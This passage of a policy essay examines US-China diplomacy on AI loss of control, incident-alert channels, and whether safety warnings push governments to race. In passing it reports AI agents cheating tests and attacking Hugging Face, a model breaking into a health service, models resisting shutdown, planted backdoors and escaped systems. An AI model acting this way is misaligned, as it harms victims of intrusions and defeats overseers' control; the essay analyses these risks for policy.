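Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. In the last stage of Wu's plan, AI would improve itself, which is close to where Hendrycks and Khoja would draw MAIM's red line. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's aim.

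Other business figures care more about selling AI to industry. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that the real winners would be the firms that install AI in factories, not the ones that make the models. Chinese AI companies therefore have very different goals, and one could try to build AGI even if Chan is right that policymakers are not aiming at it.

### Promises and practice

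Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through the country's AI Industry Alliance, according to China Daily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. It also found that none of the Chinese developers that signed international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere had a patchy record too.

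American developers have at least published more about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks, but says these have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack independent audits. The best Chinese equivalent comes from Zhou's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory rather than a company. The laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with test results.

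Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies test for the most serious risks far less than American ones do. He thinks this is partly because Chinese companies already have so many legal duties that they are less inclined to add voluntary tests, while American companies have had few duties and so more room to test voluntarily. If so, Beijing's strict regulation of content may have made Chinese companies less careful about losing control of their AI.

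The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tests Chinese models. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine as medium risk and only four as safer. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the academy's reported results don't name the model, so customers and foreign governments can't tell which company has a problem.

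Openly released models raise another difficulty, because their developers cannot recall the copies or enforce safeguards on them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was only a few months behind the best American systems in ability but far behind in safety. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not see the release of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That view may be reasonable for today's models, since the main concern is misuse, but it would be dangerous if a model could act on its own and resist shutdown.

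Chinese AI companies showed signs of greater caution in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department, the developer of the Kimi models had limited their use for hacking, and GLM-5.3 had been released in stages. It also covered DeepSeek's efforts against "reward hacking", the kind of cheating on tests that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. But in May Concordia AI found that protection against misuse was improving while protection against loss of control had stalled.

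### How experts reach the leadership

Experts sometimes speak to China's top leaders directly. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary gives his subject but not his advice, so outsiders can't tell whether he mentioned losing control of AI.

The connection between scientists and policy is easier to trace in technical standards. In early 2026 TC260, the committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, set up a working group on AI safety led by Zhou Bowen. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #26*, took this as a sign that the issue had become a higher priority. That September TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework, which warns that AI might improve itself beyond human control and describes models resisting shutdown. Zhou and his colleagues study these risks, but the document doesn't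 show who proposed the wording.

Yao, Zeng and Xue have another platform in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched at a summit in France in February 2025. MIRI calls it China's own AI safety institute. But its founders built it themselves, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says it faces substantial challenges at home. The association gives foreigners somebody to talk to, but it doesn't give its scientists power over Chinese companies.

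Sheehan asked people involved in the 2025 version of the framework what its new language on safety meant. They said the issue was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. The following May, he told ChinaTalk that he had heard conflicting accounts of how officials were reacting to Claude Mythos, an American model with exceptional hacking skills. Some thought it was an ordinary cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken. Experts probably have the most influence while officials are this undecided.

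So far they have had more success getting loss of control into official documents than slowing AI development. A senior legal scholar has called for giving the central government the power to pause the development or use of AI that poses an existential risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Zhou's working group can recommend tests, but such a law would let the government stop a company that failed them.

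## What have the United States and China agreed about losing control of AI?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not agreed to slow AI development. An agreement can be better evidence of what governments believe than a speech, because each side has to accept the other's wording and may have to act on it. But leaders may sign an AI agreement only to make a summit look successful.

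### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden administration officials met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the delegations as mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted toward politics and trade, and the Chinese side reportedly dismissed American concern about runaway AI as academic.

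That remark may mean that the Chinese government thought losing control of AI was unlikely, or only that the diplomats it sent cared more about chips. The diplomats did not speak for every Chinese official, since regulators included the danger in the first AI Safety Governance Framework four months later.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each government already had its own reasons for the policy, and the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement limits what leaders may hand over to a machine but doesn't address a machine that takes control without permission.

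### The Beijing summit

Trump met Xi in Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026. The summit produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

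Bessent was describing a plan against misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest in talks to April 7, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic shared the model with selected organizations so they could strengthen their defenses. None of them was Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. China therefore had good reason to want talks even if it did not fear rogue AI, because an American company had a powerful hacking tool that Chinese defenders could not study.

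### Two versions of the September agreement

Officials held the first session of the new dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited the country from September 23 to 25. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that day, although American officials had already announced plans for an incident line.

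Each government then published its own list of results. The table compares the White House text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
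| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing |

The passages are so similar that officials almost certainly drafted them together. They differ mainly in their name for the technology. According to The Korea Times, Trump prefers "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Anyone reading only the American text might think the two governments had opened talks about machines far more capable than people. The talks may cover such machines, but they could also cover only chatbots and drones.

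Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted the new term. Two days after the Foreign Ministry published its list, Guo still called the talks a dialogue on AI, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Neither passage on AI specifies the risks, which could include loss of control but also terrorism, hacking or unemployment. This vagueness probably made agreement easier, and it makes the September texts weak evidence that either government fears losing control.

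The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A two-country treaty might not count as global governance, but foreign inspectors in American data centers could well meet the same objection.

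According to the Chinese list, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It could help officers find out quickly whether damage from an escaped AI system was an attack. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such steps could make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

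### What would trigger an alert?

Bessent gave the fullest account of American plans on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He warned that both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

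This was an American agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither testing before release nor human authority over important decisions. A week after Bessent's speech, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, which incidents would warrant an alert or what either side should do after one.

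Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. The passages that the two governments published about the channel do not include that threshold. The governments could also disagree about which incidents meet it. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, and neither China nor the United States was the victim, but Beijing might still want to know that an American model had broken into a government's computers.

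A threshold that is too low may send officials so many alerts that they stop taking them seriously, while one that is too high may delay the first alert until after the system has spread to the other country. Governments also depend on companies to tell them what has happened. OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not have told Washington in time for a prompt warning.

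If Washington told Beijing that an American AI system had escaped and might be inside Chinese power stations, Chinese officials would have to decide whether this was an honest warning or a cover story for a cyberattack. To help them find the system, the Americans might have to explain which software flaws it was using, but China could use the same flaws to break into American networks.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Christopher LaRoche also drew on Cold War crisis contacts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

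### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

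The Chinese account, a Xinhua report that the Guangming website carried as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention an understanding about military decisions. According to the report, Xi called for better coordination against AI's security risks and repeated his usual line about human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, but the public evidence comes from the American side. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

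If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But it may require less, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is "involved" in the decision without having much control over it. The understanding mainly addresses the danger of trusting military AI too much. It could still limit the damage from a loss of control, since an escaped system could do less harm if it had never been able to launch weapons.

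Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The guardrails could therefore be anything from a ban on self-improving AI to a commitment to further talks.

It is less clear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Two days before the leaders met, neither government had announced a separate date for it, and Xinhua's report of their meeting does not mention one. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. If experts met separately to compare testing methods, the results do not seem to be public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

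### No promise to slow down

The September passages on AI do not limit the size or abilities of AI systems, pause AI that improves itself, set red lines, or provide for inspections. A government could comply with them fully while building superintelligence as fast as possible.

The United States made it fairly clear around the Shenzhen meeting that it intended to stay ahead of China in AI. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. When Bessent described the military understanding, he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, which he called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

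Each government has also suspected that a slowdown would help the other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. China's leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to give the United States an advantage.

Specialists disagree about how much the dialogue should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes the two countries will agree on red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled hacking and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals go too far. They want technical experts to exchange methods for finding and reducing risks, without either side making its own restraint depend on the other's. Red lines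 might come later, once the two countries trust each other more.

Their approach is the most likely to survive the current distrust. It could also help create the "common knowledge" of the risks that Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation. If Chinese engineers showed American officials a model that had resisted shutdown in a test, each side would learn something about what the other feared.

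An exchange of test results might convince both governments that racing is dangerous, but it would not include the conditional promise that could reassure each side in an assurance game. Without that promise from the other, each government might still race.

### Whose systems do they fear?

Agreeing to an incident channel is weak evidence that a government fears its own AI. The channel has to carry warnings in both directions, and a government might want one because it fears that its own system will escape and that the rival will mistake the damage for an attack. But a government that was sure its own AI was safe could also want the channel, because it would expect to hear quickly about the rival's accidents and never have to send a warning itself.

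According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that either government should be able to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. He thus accepted that an American model could cause an emergency serious enough to report to Beijing, which was hard to deny after the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese officials have said less about sending warnings. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named only American models as hacking threats, so his government may expect mainly to receive warnings.

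A government may keep racing even if it expects to send warnings. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both kept building more nuclear weapons even though they knew their own could cause a disaster.

To fulfill its duty to send warnings, a government would have to hear about accidents in time. It could require AI companies to report an escaped system within hours, decide which official would contact the other country, and rehearse the call. The September texts leave all of this to later talks.

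## Can the argument lead officials to race harder?

The argument may lead some officials to race harder, because it includes the claim that a superintelligence could defeat every army on Earth. An official who fears losing control of such a system may want to slow down, but one who is more impressed by its power may want to hurry. Even an official who accepts the whole argument can find reasons to hurry, such as gaining time for safety work or beating a more careless rival.

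The two-state game shows how a briefing could backfire. With the original scores, a government whose rival holds back should hold back too if the risk of losing control is above 3.6 percent. Suppose a briefing convinces it that catastrophe would be twice as bad as it had thought (−200 instead of −100), but also that victory would be worth 50 instead of 10. The threshold rises to 17.6 percent, so the government is willing to accept a greater risk of losing control even though it now fears superintelligence more.

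### Buying time with a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing on safety grounds in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected "extreme safety risks" once AI began to improve itself quickly. He thought engineers might need to stop for six months during that period, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead of its rival could use part of its lead to do this, but a country two months ahead could not do so without falling behind.

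Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" because each government would have a strong reason to cheat. Any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind could be permanent. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because both kept thousands of weapons, so a few more built in secret would have changed little. A secret AI project, by contrast, could overturn the balance of power. Aschenbrenner would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Under that deal, China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference.

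Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this plan would work. They point to the risks of a Chinese attack and of dictatorship at home. They also doubt that the US government would use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

The problem goes beyond one administration. To win support for a crash program, leaders have to persuade the public and the military that every month counts. Later, they would have to persuade the same people to accept a six-month delay. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, but continued the work after Germany surrendered. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead.

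A government also can't be sure how long its lead is. Suppose American intelligence agencies estimate it at 12 months but say it could be anywhere from 6 to 18. Officials who refuse to risk falling behind can spend at most 6 months on safety, and they might spend only 3 after a report of a new Chinese data center.

Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, while the United States was ahead, which partly tested whether a country would give up some of its lead to slow down. A president who feared losing control of superintelligence might have decided differently, but officials who value a lead for its own sake find it hard to give up.

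The risk also depends on how a country gets ahead. A post in *chanamessinger's shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a lead gained mainly by protecting AI models from theft would add little risk, but staying ahead by developing AI faster could create the race that Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid. Aschenbrenner wanted to do both, but an official could accept his advice about theft without accepting that the country needs to develop AI faster.

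### Putting the work under government control

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The outline of his essay published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) includes the line "No startup can handle superintelligence." An official who distrusts AI companies could agree and want the government to take over the work and finish it quickly.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, spent a year studying how such a project might succeed or fail. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and researchers at leading AI companies. They discussed loss of control with 12 current or former company researchers, who typically put the chance at 10 to 80 percent. Researchers with a financial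 stake in the companies gave much the same answers as those without one. This is some evidence that the warnings are not self-serving, although the sample is small.

Harris and Harris see several reasons for government involvement:

- Companies have little commercial reason to pay for control methods that would work on a superintelligence.
- Many company insiders expect their bosses to ignore signs that a model is deceptive if they are under pressure to release it.
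- A foreign spy who tampered with the training data could leave a hidden "backdoor" and later take over the finished system.

They would give the project a large budget for control research and put one official, who reports directly to the project's leaders, in charge of control. Several leaders would have to approve the riskiest steps, and the project would need a way to halt if control looked too difficult. These are good safeguards, but none requires a race, and the government could impose most of them on private companies.

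Harris and Harris nevertheless treat uncertainty about control, which is usually a reason for caution, as a reason to compete harder. Because nobody knows how hard superintelligence will be to control, they want the United States to delay China's progress and extend its own lead "by any means necessary". They do accept that if the United States got very close to superintelligence without the tools to control it, going on could create more problems than it solved. They would rather develop narrower systems first, but they blacked out parts of the public version that deal with those systems, so readers can't judge how much safer the narrower systems would be.

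One interview by Harris and Harris shows how easily a warning can turn into support for a government project. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, told them that if legislators knew how badly one AI laboratory might be compromised, many would want to "shut this all down". Harris and Harris explain that the executive wanted to move the most sensitive work out of such companies, not end it.

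Secrecy is the weakest part of the case for a government project. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the United States could not hide the energy use of a superintelligence project from its adversaries. Intelligence specialists told them that dividing the work among several sites would leave the links between the sites too vulnerable. China would therefore know about the project, but Americans might not learn about its mistakes. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators were able to publish some of what they found, which a classified project might not have allowed. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder.

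Officials running a secret project could also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that early studies of nuclear systems set the risk levels that engineers still use to judge defense systems. Governments have not agreed on such levels for AI, and the paper argues that the public should have a say in setting them. If officials inside a classified program decided that a 10 percent chance of losing control was better than letting China win, nobody outside the program could object.

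### Beating a more careless rival

If anyone's superintelligence could ruin every country, a government has good reason to care who builds it. Aschenbrenner warned that China might steal an American system and then overtake the United States by being less careful with it. An official who most fears losing control of superintelligence could therefore want the United States to build it first, simply because American engineers would be more careful about safety.

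To test this reasoning with made-up numbers, suppose a Chinese project would have a 40 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. An American project would have a 10 percent chance if unhurried and a 20 percent chance if racing, and the United States would win the race seven times out of ten. The total risk with a race is 26 percent. If China were certain to build superintelligence anyway, racing would reduce the risk from 40 percent to 26. But if the chance that China would build it without a race were below 65 percent, the world would be safer if the United States stayed out.

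The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what officials believe about China. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which concludes that people and organizations associated with the United States created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. An official who believes this story will put the chance that China builds superintelligence anyway close to 100 percent, and will therefore take a warning about control as a reason to build it faster.

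Talk of a race could also help start one. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing at present, but they say it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had already examined, in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, whether such talk could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely.

Either country can also easily accuse the other of carelessness. Americans can cite Matt Sheehan's view that Chinese companies test less for the most serious risks, and a Chinese official could cite the attack on Hugging Face to argue that China must build superintelligence before the reckless Americans do. If both governments reasoned this way, both would race in the belief that they were protecting humanity.

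Beating China would not stop careless developers either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. To stop them all, the winner would have to police the world, as Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would.

A government that fears a careless rival could instead help it be careful, as the United States did with the Soviet Union over nuclear safeguards. Harris and Harris warn that sabotaging a rival's AI by planting hidden flaws could cause the AI to escape control.

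### Protecting the project from sabotage

Under MAIM, officials who expect sabotage are supposed to give up their bid for superintelligence, but they might decide to protect it instead. Harris and Harris published their report a month after the MAIM proposal, and had corresponded with Dan Hendrycks about it. They also expected the great powers to sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks and his coauthors wanted those projects to stay vulnerable, but Harris and Harris recommended building a new, heavily protected data center and disrupting similar projects abroad.

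They also saw the threat as a reason to hurry. They argued that nobody could make existing data centers secure enough against China, and that some of the necessary security research would take months or years. If superintelligence might come soon, the United States might have to start building new data centers within a few months. An official who had been in no rush to build superintelligence could then feel pressure to start a project that Beijing would probably see as an attempt to build it.

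Protecting data centers has another drawback if loss of control is a real danger. A data center that could withstand Chinese attacks might also be hard for Americans to disable if an AI system took over its defenses.

However, Harris and Harris also give a reason to slow down. They believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Until that changes, they argue, faster American progress will help China at least as much as the United States. They therefore put security before further progress toward superintelligence. An official who followed these priorities would delay the most dangerous research until the laboratories were secure, even if that took years.

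### When rivalry absorbs a warning

Scholars call it "macrosecuritization" when someone presents a danger as a threat to the survival of a group larger than a nation, such as all humanity. Such warnings often fail to produce enough action. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that they usually compete with warnings that rivals threaten the nation's survival, and that great powers tend to act on the warnings about rivals. A danger to everyone calls for shared restraint, but a government that feels threatened by a rival usually turns to weapons and secrecy.

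Matthew Rendall develops this idea in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a study of the atomic bomb. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall explains that leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, or even a world government. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, societies had organized themselves around nuclear weapons, which had become difficult and expensive to get rid of. This is an example of the "Collingridge dilemma", in which a technology is easiest to stop before people know enough about it to want to stop it.

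Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, though far worse if they happen. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it as one of their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they felt they could do nothing about it. Officials could likewise believe a warning about superintelligence and keep postponing action.

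Officials might race harder because AI's dangers could come in steps. Rendall borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Suppose each new system carries a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, just below the 3.6 percent threshold in the two-state game. A government that judged each step separately might approve 20 in a row, even though their total risk would be about 46 percent.

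In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov studied the atomic debates of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, and found that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them as permanent. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) argues that states get a sense of security from the routine of nuclear deterrence, even though it endangers them.

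Some warnings have worked better. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer and to ban biological weapons, although the ban has not stopped every program. Restraint was relatively safe in both cases. Replacing the chemicals in refrigerators did not leave any country open to conquest, and the United States could give up biological weapons while keeping its nuclear ones. Warnings can fall short even when no military advantage is at stake, as with climate change, because cutting emissions is expensive.

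Superintelligence looks more like the atomic bomb to officials who see it as a weapon with a safety problem than to those who think nobody could control it, because the obvious response to a safety problem is to solve it before the enemy does. People who brief officials therefore risk encouraging a race when they emphasize the decisive advantage that superintelligence might bring, even though the loss-of-control argument starts from that advantage.

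### Changes of mind among officials

It is harder to show that the argument has made a particular official want to go faster. Michael Kuiken and Mark Beall both acknowledged the danger and still called for speed, but neither is a clear example. Kuiken had already proposed a government program to build AGI, and Beall wanted speed mainly in the economic and military race.

Ro Khanna began campaigning for a treaty instead, though he still dreads losing the AI race to China. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a description of "AI 2027" in which the characters believe they must keep developing AI or "catastrophically lose to China". The scenario is fictional, but Khanna could face a similar choice if China refused the treaty.

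Researchers could learn more by asking officials, before and after a briefing, whether their country should develop AI faster or slower. If they asked only whether officials were worried, they would count a briefing as a success even when it persuaded an official to support racing.

### Speaking of humanity or public safety

One way to avoid encouraging a race is to describe superintelligence as a threat to humanity instead of the nation. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that this would remove the rivalry. The modern idea of security developed around states and their enemies, and they argue that it encourages "us-and-them" thinking. Somebody must also decide what humanity needs, and a powerful state could present its own interests as everyone's. Beijing could easily see Aschenbrenner's plan for America to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world that way.

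Hobson and Corry also worry about emergency measures that never end. Unlike a threat, which is direct and close, a risk may be distant and uncertain, so a government that treats every risk to humanity as a security threat could always find a reason for more surveillance.

Advocates can also present AI as a public safety issue, as ControlAI does when it compares AI with bridges and medicines. A drug company can't skip trials because a foreign company might sell a similar drug first. This framing focuses on the builder and doesn't need an enemy. It may also appeal to officials who dislike talk of catastrophe, such as Vice President Vance, who already wants developers to take responsibility for their products.

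However, ordinary safety rules take time and don't bind other countries. Sooner or later an official will ask what happens if China ignores them, and an advocate who has talked only about safety rules like those for bridges will have no answer. The loss-of-control argument is useful then because it explains why winning a race to an uncontrollable system would not protect the United States.

Advocates can also make the argument harder to turn into a case for speed by asking for a law that sets the conditions for a pause in advance. An official who wants a lead so that there is time for safety work could support such a law. For example, it might require a six-month halt if a model copied itself to outside computers during testing, however close China was. An official who refused to set any such condition would probably never feel far enough ahead to stop.
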